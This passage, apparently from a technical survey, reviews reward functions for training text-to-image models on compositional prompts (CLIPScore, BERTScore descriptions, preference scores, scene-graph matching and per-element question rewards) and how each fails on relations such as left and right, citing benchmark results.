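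Both groups recovered the direction from the patches. Li and colleagues' method averages the positions of the patches that match each object's name and checks which average is further to the right. With SigLIP 2's features, it got 92.1% on the test where SigLIP 2's own score got 50.0%. However, the method needs the caption as a scene-graph triple, which identifies the subject, the object and the relation between them.

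All these tests used photographs or pasted cut-outs, but there is no obvious reason for generated pictures to be easier. If they are not, a CLIPScore reward is higher for the picture with the dog on the correct side only about half the time, so over many groups the updates affecting the dog's position mostly cancel out. Training still reinforces anything else that raises the cosine, such as a more recognizable dog.

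### Describing the picture first

In the caption-matching experiment of their DDPO paper, Black and colleagues instead gave each generated picture to LLaVA, a vision-language model, and asked "what is happening in this image?" The reward was the similarity between LLaVA's short answer and the prompt, measured with BERTScore (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019), a metric designed to compare machine-generated translations and captions with human-written ones.

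BERTScore uses a language model such as BERT to compute a vector for each word, or piece of a word, in both texts. These vectors depend on the surrounding words. Black and colleagues used the recall version:

recall = (1 / n) · Σᵢ maxⱼ (xᵢ · yⱼ)

The n vectors xᵢ represent the words of the prompt and the vectors yⱼ those of the description, all scaled to length one. Recall is the average similarity between each prompt word and the most similar word in the description. For example, the prompt might be "a dolphin riding a bike" and LLaVA's description "a man riding a bicycle". If the best matches for "riding" and "bike" each have a similarity of 0.95, and the best match for "dolphin" is "man" at 0.6, the recall over these three words is 0.83. A description that mentions a dolphin might score 0.95.

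Recall does not penalize extra material in the description. If LLaVA describes the dolphin as cycling along a beach at sunset, the beach and the sunset don't lower the reward, though they would lower a precision score, which averages over the description's words. But a detail that the picture gets right adds little to the reward unless LLaVA's description includes it.

The method also has trouble with relations, even when the description is accurate. If the prompt is "a dog to the right of a cat" and the picture shows the dog on the left, LLaVA may correctly answer "a cat to the right of a dog", which contains exactly the same words as the prompt. Li and colleagues prove that a matching score that treats captions as unordered collections of words with fixed vectors must give two such captions the same score. BERTScore avoids an exact tie only because its vectors depend on context, and the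 effect seems to be small. *An Examination of the Compositionality of Large Generative Vision-Language Models* (2023) shuffled the words of captions in four ways and found that BERTScore changed much less than scores that reflect how likely a model is to write the caption.

BERTScore rewards are also noisy. The B²-DiffuRL paper compared 768 pairs of visually indistinguishable pictures that differed only in the last of 20 denoising steps. The two CLIPScores in a pair were almost always within 0.01 of each other, but many of the BERTScores were further apart. Training on BERTScore raised the average by only 0.01 to 0.03, so the noise in one picture's reward could be as large as the whole improvement. The paper recommends CLIPScore instead, but the comparison somewhat overstates CLIPScore's advantage, because its own gains in the experiments were only about 0.01 to 0.02.

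### The dolphin on the bike

Black and colleagues built their prompts from 45 common animals and three activities: riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes. Starting from Stable Diffusion 1.4, they trained one model on all the prompts at once. In their sample pictures, the animals increasingly did the activities in the prompts, including a dolphin riding a bike, which the original model had never drawn successfully. The improvement also carried over to animals and objects that were not in the training prompts, and to a new activity in the prompt "a duck taking an exam".

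The evidence for better matching consists of sample pictures and a rising BERTScore, which was also the training reward. The pictures are fairly convincing for prompts of this kind, since anyone can see whether a dolphin is on a bike. But "a dolphin riding a bike" is an easy test of word order, because the model was unlikely to draw a bike riding a dolphin, so the experiment doesn't show that the reward could teach left and right. When the team tried prompts about numbers of animals, the model learned to write something like the number into the picture.

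Nearly all the pictures also became more like cartoons, although the prompts did not specify that style. Black and colleagues offer two explanations, neither of which they tested. The first is that pictures of animals doing household chores in the original training data were mostly cartoons, so the model learned the style along with the activity. The second is that LLaVA may recognize the contents of a simple cartoon more easily than those of a realistic picture, in which case the reward favoured cartoons.

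The later B²-DiffuRL experiments offer some evidence. Ordinary DDPO drifted toward cartoons there with CLIPScore as the reward and no LLaVA involved, so LLaVA's quirks can't be the only cause. That fits the first explanation, but it doesn't rule out a broader version of the second, in which many checkers give higher scores to simple pictures.

### Scores trained on human choices

HPS, PickScore and ImageReward are preference scores. Their developers showed people several pictures for the same prompt, recorded which ones they preferred, and fine-tuned CLIP or BLIP to give those pictures higher scores. People may prefer a picture because it matches the prompt or because it looks better, and the score mixes the two. An attractive picture with the dog on the wrong side of the cat can score higher than a plain one with the dog on the right side. Black and colleagues trained a model on ImageReward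 with four prompts. For one of them, "four wolves in the park", the model's score on a separate aesthetic measure began to fall within 25,000 scored pictures.

*Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, ICCV 2025) found that such rewards can also give better pictures lower scores. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo generated images from short prompts and from more detailed versions written by a language model. With the detailed prompts, the average aesthetic score rose from 6.56 to 6.78, but CLIP's score fell from 0.340 to 0.326, BLIP's matching score from 0.831 to 0.757 and ImageReward from 0.955 to 0.914. HPS and PickScore fell very slightly.

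Their explanation is that a picture contains information that its caption doesn't. They approximate CLIP's score as

CLIP(v, t) ≈ I(v; t) / √( I(t) · I(v) )

where I(t) and I(v) are the amounts of information in the text and the picture, and I(v; t) is the amount they share. If a caption holds 4 units and a bare picture holds the same 4, the score is 4 / √(4 · 4) = 1. A richer picture might hold those 4 units and 12 more of lighting, texture and background. Its score is 4 / √(4 · 16) = 0.5, although it contains everything the caption asked for. This is more an analogy than a derivation, since a cosine between two learned vectors doesn't measure information in this sense. It does give a reason why a reward of this type could push a model towards sparse pictures, and perhaps towards cartoons.

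The effect is weaker in another of their tests. They took pairs of pictures that people had already chosen between, and added to each pair a third that a strong model had generated from a detailed prompt. CLIP scored the third picture above the one people had chosen 52.8% of the time, close to chance. ImageReward did so 58.0% of the time, HPS v2 71.6% and PickScore 75.4%. The test assumes that the detailed picture is the better one. Even so, PickScore usually favoured it, so the bias against detail is not equally strong in all these scores.

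Ba and colleagues then used the scores as rewards for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, which scores 0.69 on GenEval before this training. Training on ImageReward raised that to 0.70, HPS v2 left it at 0.69, and PickScore lowered it to 0.66, so none of these preference scores improved composition much. With plain CLIP as the reward, training collapsed and GenEval fell to 0.13. The training method was probably part of the cause, because it backpropagated through CLIP and could follow any change of pixels that raised the score. The B²-DiffuRL experiments used CLIP's score without backpropagating through it, and their pictures stayed recognizable.

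To fix this, Ba and colleagues trained a new scorer on targets that stop rising once a picture contains what the caption describes. Extra detail does not lower the score, much as it does not lower BERTScore recall. Training with this scorer as the reward raised the GenEval score to 0.71 and the score on prompts about position from 0.25 to 0.31.

### Subtracting near-miss captions

A Stanford student project of 2026 tried to get a sharper reward out of CLIP without retraining it. For each prompt, the language model GPT-5.4-mini wrote at least six near-miss captions that changed one detail. "A red book and a yellow vase" might become "a yellow book and a red vase" or "a yellow book and a yellow vase". The reward was the margin between the true caption and the average near miss:

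reward = CLIPScore(c, v) − average over near misses c′ of CLIPScore(c′, v)

An attractive picture may score well under all of these captions, and the subtraction removes the part of the score that they share. Subtracting a group's average reward, as GRPO does, can't remove that part, because it takes the same amount off every picture in the group.

The reward is proportional to v · (c − average c′). For a prompt about left and right, that difference is again a short vector, and picture vectors hardly vary along its direction. The margin therefore removes most of the score and keeps the part where CLIP is least reliable.

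The students first checked how well CLIPScore separated true captions from near misses, on 100 photographs with six near misses each. A random ranking of the seven captions would put the true one first 14% of the time.

| Type of caption | True caption ranked first | True caption beats a single near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 40.0% | 77.6% |
| Counts | 53.3% | 77.8% |
| Spatial relations | 17.1% | 55.2% |

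The margin had some signal to use for attributes and counts, but almost none for spatial relations. Even these results come from ranking captions for a given photograph, whereas a reward has to rank pictures for a given caption.

They then trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DDPO, passing once through 5,600 prompts from the benchmark T2I-CompBench++.

| Skill | Original model | Trained on CLIPScore | Trained on the margin |
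|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 0.387 | 0.389 | 0.392 |
| Counts | 0.451 | 0.449 | 0.437 |
| Spatial relations | 0.274 | 0.288 | 0.281 |
| Other relations | 0.762 | 0.775 | 0.788 |
| Complex prompts | 0.636 | 0.632 | 0.641 |

The margin scored higher in three rows, but the differences are tiny. Its largest gain, on other relations, is also the least trustworthy, because the benchmark measures that skill with CLIPScore. Neither reward rose much during training, so the models had barely learned anything by the time the students compared them. The result is therefore weak evidence of what the margin would do in a longer run.

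The students suggest combining the margin with a stronger checker, which would have to output a graded score rather than a chat answer. Li and colleagues also tested Qwen3.6-27B this way, by comparing the probabilities it assigned to its possible answers. In tests of left and right, it picked the true caption 74.8% of the time, compared with 89.7% in chat and 49.6% for CLIP.

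## Comparing the caption's scene graph with the image's

A scene graph represents relations like "left of" and "right of" as separate elements, so a reward can check them individually, whereas similarity scores can't reliably tell them apart. The most direct method is to build one graph from the caption and another from the image, compare their elements, and base the reward on how many match.

### Scoring one graph against another

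*SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) introduced this kind of scoring to grade machine-written captions of photographs. Earlier metrics counted shared runs of words. By that measure, "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" resembles "A giraffe standing on top of a green field", because they share five words in a row. SPICE instead breaks each caption into small claims. The giraffe caption shares none of the six claims in the first caption: there is a girl, there is a court, the girl is young, the girl is standing, the court is a tennis court, and the girl is on top of the court.

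The score combines precision and recall. If the graph under test has I elements, the reference graph has C, and M of them match, then

precision = M / I, recall = M / C, F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) = 2M / (C + I)

A relation counts as a match only if the subject, the relation and the object all match. Anderson and colleagues gave no partial credit because relations such as "in" and "on" are so common that finding one between the wrong objects means little.

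Across the systems entered in a 2015 captioning contest, SPICE correlated at 0.88 with human judgments, compared with 0.53 and 0.43 for two leading word-matching metrics. That test used each system's average over many captions, so errors in individual graphs could cancel out. A reward has to rank individual pictures, which is harder.

SPICE builds both of its scene graphs from text, taking the reference graph from human-written captions, and doesn't use the photograph. Using this method as a reward for image generation means comparing a reference graph built from the caption with a graph built from the generated image, which requires a second tool to extract graphs from images.

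The paper also points out, in a short section on "gameability", that a captioning system could raise its SPICE score by listing objects, attributes and relations with no regard for grammar, because SPICE doesn't check whether sentences are well formed. Matching graphs for images similarly doesn't check whether the picture looks right, so a five-legged dog still counts as a dog.

### Turning the caption into elements

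SPICE uses a parser to find the grammatical links between words, then applies nine rules to those links. One rule makes an adjective an attribute of its noun, so "young girl" becomes (girl, young). A parsing mistake can ruin the graph. The survey *Video Description* (2018) gives the example "white dog swimming through river". If the parser takes "swimming" for an object and "dog" for one of its attributes, hardly anything in a correct picture will match the graph.

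Trained parsers make fewer such mistakes, but long captions remain difficult. *FACTUAL* (2023) trained a language model to convert captions into graphs. Its graphs were exactly right for 79.4% of ordinary test captions, but for only 38.7% on a harder test based on caption length. Most elements were still correct, as the graphs' average SPICE score against the correct ones was 92.2 on the first test and 80.8 on the second.

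General-purpose language models can now do the same job from a written instruction. *Graph2Scene* (2026), which uses the resulting graph to guide generation rather than as a reward, tells its model to copy relation words exactly from the caption and to add a relation only where the caption implies one. These instructions should reduce invented relations, though the model can still attach an adjective to the wrong noun.

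The program parses each caption once, so every picture in a GRPO group is compared with the same graph, and generating more pictures does not average out a parsing error. If the parser wrongly attaches "white" to the dog, training reinforces pictures of a white dog.

*From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies* (2026) tested faulty scene graphs on a related task, training an editor that rewrites a user's prompt before it reaches the image generator. The editor also received a scene graph of the prompt. With a cleaned-up graph, it scored 80.7 on the paper's structural measure. Adding false objects and swapping relations lowered the score to 79.8, and heavier damage lowered it to 77.9. With the parser's raw output, the score was 73.7, while an editor that received no graph scored 75.3, so a poor parse can be worse than none. Because the graph was an input to the editor, these figures don't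 directly measure the harm from a faulty reward.

A caption generated from a scene graph doesn't need to be parsed, because its graph is already known. *CAST* (2026) assembled 1,024 training prompts this way, by sampling objects with counts and attributes, linking them with spatial relations, and turning each graph into a fluent sentence. The sentence may still express the graph badly.

### Extracting a graph from the picture

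Extraction from images is much less accurate. *SceneGraphVLM* (Makarov, Gizetdinov and Yudin, 2026) compared many extractors on PSG, a set of photographs with annotated scene graphs. Under strict scoring, an extracted relation counts as correct only if the relation and both object names match the annotation and both bounding boxes overlap the annotated ones enough. Under lenient scoring, a language model also accepts different words for the same thing, such as "man" for "person".

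| Extractor | Object F1, strict | Object F1, lenient | Relation F1, strict | Relation F1, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Gemini-3-flash | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| R1-SGG | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| SceneGraphVLM | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

The first two are general-purpose models prompted with an instruction, and the other two were trained on scene graphs. Even the best extractor did far worse on relations than on objects. Some of the relations it was marked wrong for may be correct, because annotators rarely label every relation in a busy photograph.

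One reason for the gap is that an extractor must find both objects to get a relation right. In *Reasoning-Aware Relational Representation Learning for Open-Vocabulary Scene Graph Generation*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that their method's 50 most confident guesses included 49.9% of the annotated relations when they supplied the correct object boxes, but 19.6% when a detector had to find the objects first. The two tests also differed in which relations the method had seen in training, so faulty detection may not explain the whole drop.

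Their results also show how strongly extractors favour common relations. With detected objects, ACC had the highest overall recall, finding 24.0% of the relations. Its recall was only 4.3% when averaged over relation types, so that rare ones counted as much as "on". The new method raised that average to 10.4%, but its overall recall was lower than ACC's. A generator trained against such an extractor would seldom receive credit for drawing an unusual relation correctly.

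A generated picture of one dog and one cat should be easier to analyse than a street scene, so these figures probably understate accuracy on simple prompts. They are more relevant to long compositional prompts, where generators most need help.

### Matching the elements

Once the program has both graphs, it must decide which elements are the same. Exact matching requires identical words. SPICE also reduces words to their base form and accepts synonyms from the WordNet dictionary. This made little difference in the captioning contest, where the correlation with human judgments was 0.88 with SPICE's matching and 0.84 with exact matching. It matters more when the words come from a vision-language model. As the table shows, lenient scoring raised Gemini-3-flash's object F1 from 0.29 to 0.48.

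Matching synonyms does not cover every case. WordNet lists a puppy as a kind of dog, not as a synonym for one. Suppose the generator correctly draws a brown dog to the right of a white cat, but the extractor labels the dog a puppy. The dog then fails to match, and so do its colour and position. Only the cat and its colour match, so F1 is 2 · 2 / (5 + 5) = 0.4.

If that happens to one picture in a group of four correct pictures, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.4. The mislabelled picture gets an advantage of −1.73, and training makes pictures like it less likely. Random mislabelling would average out over many groups. But an extractor is more likely to write "puppy" when the dog looks young, so training would gradually make the dogs look older.

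A third option is to compare word vectors, as BERTScore does. *Compile Scene Graphs with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which introduced R1-SGG, tried this in training a graph extractor. Its stricter reward requires exact labels. A relaxed version uses the cosine similarity between the names of the extracted and annotated objects, so "puppy" earns some credit where the annotation has "dog". Graded credit helps when every sample in a group would otherwise score zero. Applying the same method to relations would be risky, since "left of" and "right of" occur in very similar sentences and are likely to have similar vectors.

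Relations also need a standard form. The extractor may output (cat, left of, dog) for a picture that satisfies (dog, right of, cat). The two triples mean the same thing but don't match word for word. A program can fix this case by rewriting every "left of" as "right of" with the objects swapped. A triple such as (dog, beside, cat) is harder to score because it is true of the picture but doesn't show whether the dog is on the correct side.

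When a picture contains several objects of the same kind, the program must also keep track of which is which. SPICE merges them into one node. Suppose the caption is "a brown dog to the right of a white cat", and the picture shows a brown dog to the left of a white cat and a black dog to the right of it. The merged graph has a single dog that is both brown and to the right of the cat. All five caption elements (dog, cat, brown dog, white cat, dog to the right of cat) match, although neither dog in the picture is both brown and on the right. A reward that used merged graphs could therefore train a generator to put a dog on each side of every cat.

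*PoSh* (Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin et al., 2025) reports a similar fault in scores for long image descriptions. In its example, a description says that the central figure in a painting is pouring water, when another man is doing so. SPICE scored this description higher than a more accurate one.

One-to-one matching solves the problem by pairing each object in the caption with a single object in the picture. In the two-dog picture, one element fails whichever dog the program chooses, so the score is 4 of 5. R1-SGG and SceneGraphVLM both match this way, and SceneGraphVLM finds the best pairing partly from the positions of the objects' boxes. A caption has no boxes, so a reward for image generation would have to pair objects by their names, attributes and relations alone.

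### Precision, recall and the background

The caption is still "a brown dog to the right of a white cat", with five elements. If both graphs were perfect and the matching made no mistakes, several pictures would score as follows.

| Picture | Elements in picture | Matches | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, blank background | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correct, with a second brown dog, blank background | 7 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
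| Dog on the wrong side, blank background | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Correct, five background elements | 10 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Brown dog alone, blank background | 2 | 2 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Colours swapped, two background objects | 7 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

Adding unwanted objects, such as the second dog, can never lower recall, and sometimes raises it by producing a missing match.

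F1 does penalize the second dog, but it penalizes grass, a fence and a tree in the same way. As a result, the picture with the dog on the wrong side of the cat scores 0.80, while a correct picture with an ordinary background scores 0.67. This is not a quirk of the example. For a caption with C elements, a picture that gets one relation or attribute wrong on a blank background scores (C − 1) / C. A correct picture with b background elements scores 2C / (2C + b). The correct picture has the lower score whenever

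b > 2C / (C − 1)

For a five-element caption, three background elements are enough. As captions get longer, the threshold approaches two. A picture with 39 elements, the average number of objects and relations in a Visual Genome annotation, would score 0.23 even if it matched the dog-and-cat caption completely.

The effect grows stronger as training succeeds. Suppose all four pictures in a GRPO group are correct and have 0, 2, 5 and 10 background elements. Their F1 scores are 1, 0.83, 0.67 and 0.5, and their advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Since the dog and the cat are already right in every picture, the whole update pushes the model to remove the background. With recall as the reward, all four would score 1 and have an advantage of zero. Giving precision a smaller weight than recall wouldn't help much. Once recall reaches 1, only precision can still change the score, and dividing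 by the group's standard deviation magnifies even small differences.

F1 suits SPICE because a machine-written caption is supposed to be true of the photograph, and a claim that appears in none of the human captions is often false. SPICE also merges the claims from several human captions, which makes the reference graph fuller. But the prompt for an image generator is usually a single sentence that leaves most of the picture open. Someone who asks for a dog and a cat also expects a setting, even though the prompt doesn't mention one.

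A compromise would be to count as false only extra instances of things the caption mentions. The second dog would then lower the score, but the grass would not. This would catch most errors in number, though adding a horse the caption doesn't mention would still not lower the score.

*SG-Adapter* (2024) had GPT-4V list the objects and triples in a generated picture, then compared these lists with the caption's using intersection over union instead of F1. Intersection over union is M / (C + I − M), which equals F1 / (2 − F1), so it ranks pictures in the same order as F1 and has the same bias against backgrounds. The bias does less harm here because *SG-Adapter* used the scores only to evaluate finished models.

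### Counting edits instead

Graph edit distance measures how different two graphs are by the smallest total weight of changes that turns one into the other, where each change inserts, deletes or relabels an object or relation. *Graph Edit Distance Reward* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) used it for image search with instructions such as "remove big cube to the right of purple object". The system converted the starting image into a graph, edited the graph to follow the instruction, and looked for images with a similar graph. A policy gradient trained the part of the system that interpreted the instructions, with one minus the edit distance as the reward. An earlier reward gave 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, so a nearly correct edit scored no higher than a useless one.

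If every change counts as one edit, the picture with the dog on the wrong side of the cat is one edit away from the caption, since only the relation needs a new label. The picture with swapped colours and two background objects is four edits away, because two objects need relabelling and two need deleting. The correct picture with five background elements is five edits away, so it ranks below the one with swapped colours.

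The penalty for each kind of edit is adjustable, however. If deleting something from the image's graph carries no penalty, the background and the second dog no longer affect the score. A small penalty for deleting extra dogs and cats, and none for deleting anything else, would give the same compromise as before. Finding the set of edits with the lowest total penalty is slow for large graphs, but that would rarely matter for captions of this length.

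### Invented relations in SceneGraphVLM

Training a graph extractor involves the same choice between recall and F1. R1-SGG learned to extract graphs by reinforcement learning with rewards for recall. On PSG it found 36.4% of the annotated relations, more than any other extractor that Makarov and colleagues tested, but only 10.5% of the relations in its output were correct. The recall reward had encouraged extra guesses, because they raised the score when they were right without lowering it when they were wrong.

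To discourage this, Makarov and colleagues added rewards for precision and F1 when they trained SceneGraphVLM, along with penalties for objects and relations that match nothing in the annotation. Its relation precision rose from 27.2% before reinforcement learning to 33.8% after, and its recall rose from 19.4% to 21.7%. This is a fairer comparison than one between the two extractors, which differ in more than their rewards.

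The penalties created the opposite risk, that the model would learn to leave its graphs empty. When a photograph has no annotated relations, any relation in the output counts as false, so the model can avoid a penalty only by listing none. Makarov and colleagues removed such photographs from the training data for this reason. *SGG-R³* (2026), another extractor, uses F1 to reward the list of object types, which the paper says is meant to prevent reward hacking.

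Both projects trained models that describe images rather than generate them. Such a model should report only what is in the photograph, so the annotation is a reasonable standard for precision. But a generated image may include things the caption doesn't mention, so the same correction would penalize harmless scenery.

### Scene-Bench and human judgment

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes a Scene?*, built a benchmark for generated images called Scene-Bench. Its score, SGScore, is

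SGScore = ½ · (share of the graph's objects found) + ½ · (share of its relations found)

The formula compares the requested graph with the picture's graph, but the program doesn't extract a full graph from the picture. Instead, a vision-language model answers a yes-or-no question about each requested object and a multiple-choice question about each relation. This avoids much of the difficulty of extracting a graph, because the model doesn't have to list everything in the scene.

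The score has no precision term, so background objects that aren't in the caption don't lower it. It also leaves out attributes. The white dog to the right of the brown cat gets full marks despite the swapped colors, while the brown dog on the wrong side of the white cat gets 0.5. To justify leaving out attributes, Chen, Wu and colleagues prompted generators for single objects with and without an attribute, such as "apple" and "red apple", and found little difference. Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced the plain object 93.9% of the time and the object with its attribute 90.1%. But SDXL's GenEval results showed that single objects are the easy case.

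The paper compares SGScore with human judgment on 1,000 photographs. For each photograph, three annotators saw four versions generated by different systems and chose the one that best preserved the objects and relations. The paper's own method came first most often, both in the annotators' choices and by SGScore, and the paper presents this agreement as confirmation of the score.

People and SGScore agreed much less on individual choices, picking the same image in 1,181 of 3,000 comparisons, or 39%. Unrelated choices would have agreed about 36% of the time, given how often each chose each system. Ties may explain part of the low agreement, since several pictures of a simple scene can get the same SGScore. The annotators also compared the pictures with a photograph, not with a graph. Still, the result supports using SGScore to compare systems on average far more than to rank individual pictures,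 which a reward must do.

Replacing the vision-language model that checks the images hardly changed the average scores. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored between 51.8 and 55.7 on the same test with four different checkers. That is reassuring for a benchmark, but checkers with similar averages can still disagree about which images are correct.

Scene-Bench also includes a feedback method for correcting images. When the checker finds missing objects or relations, the program collects them in a smaller graph, generates a reference image from that graph, and combines it with the original image to make a new one. The method doesn't train the generator, which still has the same weaknesses on the next prompt.

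On 5,000 scenes, Stable Diffusion 1.5 started with an SGScore of 54.6. Rewriting the graph as a detailed description raised this to 62.1, and the feedback step raised it to 67.0. For SDXL, the scores were 65.5, 74.2 and 77.3. The detailed descriptions account for more than half of the improvement for both models. The same kind of checker found the errors and graded the results, so some of the remaining gain may come from fitting the images to the checker.

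### Training a generator on the match

No published work appears to have trained a diffusion model with a reward that compares the caption's full scene graph with one extracted from the image. The closest is *Bridging the Gap* (2024), which fine-tuned Stable Diffusion with a reward that compares only the types of objects and how many there are of each. One model extracts these from the caption, a detector called YOLOS finds the objects in the image, and the reward is a score for how well the two results agree.

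*From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies* trains a prompt editor, not the image generator, using a reward based partly on scene graphs. When the weight on the structural part of the reward rose from 0.4 to 0.8, the gain in aesthetic score shrank from 0.69 to 0.61.

The published training results for image generators come from rewards that use questions or detectors instead of comparing scene graphs. Gao and colleagues trained SimpleAR-0.5B, a small autoregressive generator, with questions derived from scene graphs. *Synthetic Curriculum Reinforces Compositional Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) also samples scene graphs and turns them into yes-or-no questions. *CAST* applies a separate test for each element to the large image models FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Image-2512.

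Speed is probably not the reason, since SceneGraphVLM extracts a graph in about 0.64 seconds. Accuracy and matching are more likely obstacles. Ananthram and colleagues used questions instead of matching to score image descriptions, and they also used the score to train a model that writes them. If one text calls three figures a "trio" and another describes each person separately, the first graph has no element that matches any one person in the second. A language model that reads the second text can still answer correctly when asked whether it describes a trio.

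## Asking one question for each element of the scene graph

The graph-based reward that researchers use most often in training needs only the caption's graph. A program turns each element into a question, such as "Is the dog to the right of the cat?", and a vision-language model answers it from the picture. The reward is usually the share of answers that match the caption. Unlike a comparison of two graphs, this method accepts a puppy as a dog and doesn't penalize a background fence that the caption doesn't mention.

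### Writing the questions

Researchers first built such scores to compare finished generators, not to train them. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, gave each caption to the language model GPT-3, which listed the caption's elements and wrote two questions about each. For the word "three" in "a photo of three dogs", the questions were "are there three dogs?", with the answer yes, and "how many dogs are there?", with 1, 2, 3 and 4 as choices. A second language model then answered the questions from the caption alone, and the program discarded those on which the two models disagreed. When people checked 1,000 of the remaining questions, they found only 7 unreasonable. A vision-language model answered the remaining questions from the picture, and the score was its accuracy:

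score = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[answer from the picture = answer from the caption]

N is the number of questions, which averages 6.3 per caption. The rank correlation with human judgments was 0.60, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore and 0.34 for methods that first describe the picture in words.

Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, found faults in TIFA's questions. Two experts reviewed the questions for 30 captions and judged that 78.5% of TIFA's asked about a single fact. "Is there a blue motorcycle?" asks about two, so a "no" could mean that the motorcycle is red or that there isn't one. Only 65.4% of TIFA's questions were unique. "Is there a motorcycle?" and "what type of vehicle is this?" both test for the motorcycle, so a picture without one is marked down on both. Averaging the answers therefore gives unintended extra weight to any fact that is tested more than once.

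Their replacement follows four rules. Each question covers one fact, the questions together cover the whole caption and nothing else, no question repeats another, and the program skips a question when an earlier answer has made it meaningless. A language model first lists the caption's elements, then writes a question for each, and finally records which questions depend on which. Splitting the work into three steps left room for more than 20 worked examples in each, compared with fewer than 10 when the model did everything at once. The same experts found that 96.5% of the resulting questions covered one fact and 97.5% were unique.

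A few questions still could not be answered by looking at the picture. From a caption about giraffes "in their enclosure", the model generated a question about whether the enclosure belonged to the giraffes. Such a question adds only a little noise to a benchmark score averaged over many captions, but in training it adds noise to the reward for every picture generated from that caption.

### Questions that depend on other questions

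Vision-language models sometimes answer that there is no motorcycle in a picture and then that the motorcycle is blue. To prevent this, Cho and colleagues arrange the questions in a directed graph. For the caption "a brown dog to the right of a white cat", the question "Is the dog brown?" depends on "Is there a dog?", and the question about position depends on both "Is there a dog?" and "Is there a cat?" If the answer to "Is there a cat?" is no, the program skips the questions about the cat's colour and the dog's position relative to it.

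A program can count a skipped question as wrong or leave it out of the average, and the choice matters a good deal when the score is used as a reward.

| Picture | Skipped questions count as wrong | Skipped questions left out |
|---|---|---|
| Brown dog alone | 2 of 5 = 0.40 | 2 of 3 = 0.67 |
| White dog to the left of a brown cat | 2 of 5 = 0.40 | 2 of 5 = 0.40 |

If the program leaves skipped questions out of the score, a generator gets a higher reward for omitting the cat than for drawing it in the wrong colour and place. Counting skipped questions as wrong removes that incentive.

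### Using the checker's confidence

Before a vision-language model outputs "yes" or "no", it computes a probability for each. VQAScore, a metric from 2024, uses the probability of "yes" to a single question about whether the picture matches the whole caption. The same method can score questions about single elements.

If the checker answers only yes or no, and the dog is on the wrong side in every picture in a GRPO group, the question about position provides no training signal. If the checker gives probabilities instead, it might score that question 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 in a group of four, and training would favour the last picture. This helps if the dog in that picture is nearly in the right place, but not if the higher score reflects only the checker's uncertainty.

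*From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies* gives a mathematical argument for using probabilities in the reward. If the reward is the average of K probabilities, changing them by a total of d moves the reward by at most d/K. A reward that counts only the probabilities above a threshold has no such limit, because with a threshold of 0.5, a change from 0.49 to 0.51 flips an element from wrong to right. If a single element's probability varies uniformly within δ of the threshold, the thresholded reward has a variance of 1/4 however small δ is, while the probability itself has a variance of δ²/3. For δ = 0.03, the standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.017.

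GRPO weakens this advantage because dividing by the group's standard deviation scales the 0.017 back up if nothing else in the group varies. Probabilities can also be less accurate than written answers, as they were for Qwen3.6-27B in the left-right tests by Li and colleagues.

### Generate Any Scene

Generate Any Scene avoids parsing errors by starting from the graph. It first chooses how many objects, attributes and relations to include and how they connect. It then fills in this structure from lists of 28,787 objects, 1,494 attributes and 10,492 relations, and may add an art style or viewpoint. Fixed grammar rules turn the graph into a caption, using phrases like "the first" and "the second" to distinguish identical objects. Templates turn the same graph into questions, such as "What color is the sphere?" and "What is to the left of the cube?" Writing the questions takes almost no computation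 because it doesn't require a language model. A checker that always agrees can't pass these questions, though it could pass yes-or-no ones.

The team used 10,000 of these captions to train the autoregressive SimpleAR-0.5B with GRPO. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model, answered the questions, and the reward was the share it got right. They compared the resulting model with a version that SimpleAR's developers had trained with a CLIP reward on 11,000 captions from real datasets. Each run used each of its captions once.

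| Benchmark | Before reward training | CLIP reward | Question reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPG-Bench, overall | 78.48 | 79.66 | 80.50 |
| DPG-Bench, relations | 86.59 | 88.51 | 90.13 |
| GenEval, overall | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| GenEval, two objects | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| GenEval, position | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| GenEval, colours of two objects | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| GenAI-Bench, overall | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

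According to the paper's abstract, the question reward beats CLIP-based methods by 5% on DPG-Bench, a set of 1,065 long, detailed prompts. But the paper's results show a difference of 0.84 points, or about 1%, and a gain of only 2.02 points over the model before reward training. The two rewards differ by five points only on GenEval's position prompts. That gap is plausible, because CLIP's score carries almost no information about left and right and a question reward ought to help most there, but it comes from one model per reward.

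CLIP accounts for 0.06 of the 0.08 gained on GenEval and more than half of the gain on DPG-Bench. The two runs also used different captions, so the rest of the gain could come from the synthetic captions as much as from the questions.

Another of the team's experiments varied only the captions, this time with a diffusion model. Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated eight pictures for each of 10,000 synthetic captions, the program kept the one with the highest VQAScore, and the model trained on the best quarter of these. The team ran this cycle three times. On 400 new captions that combined familiar elements in unfamiliar ways, the average VQAScore rose from 0.582 to 0.611. With ordinary web captions and the same selection, it rose to 0.604. Ordinary captions therefore produced about three quarters of the gain, although the team used VQAScore both to select the training pictures and to measure the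 results.

### CompGen

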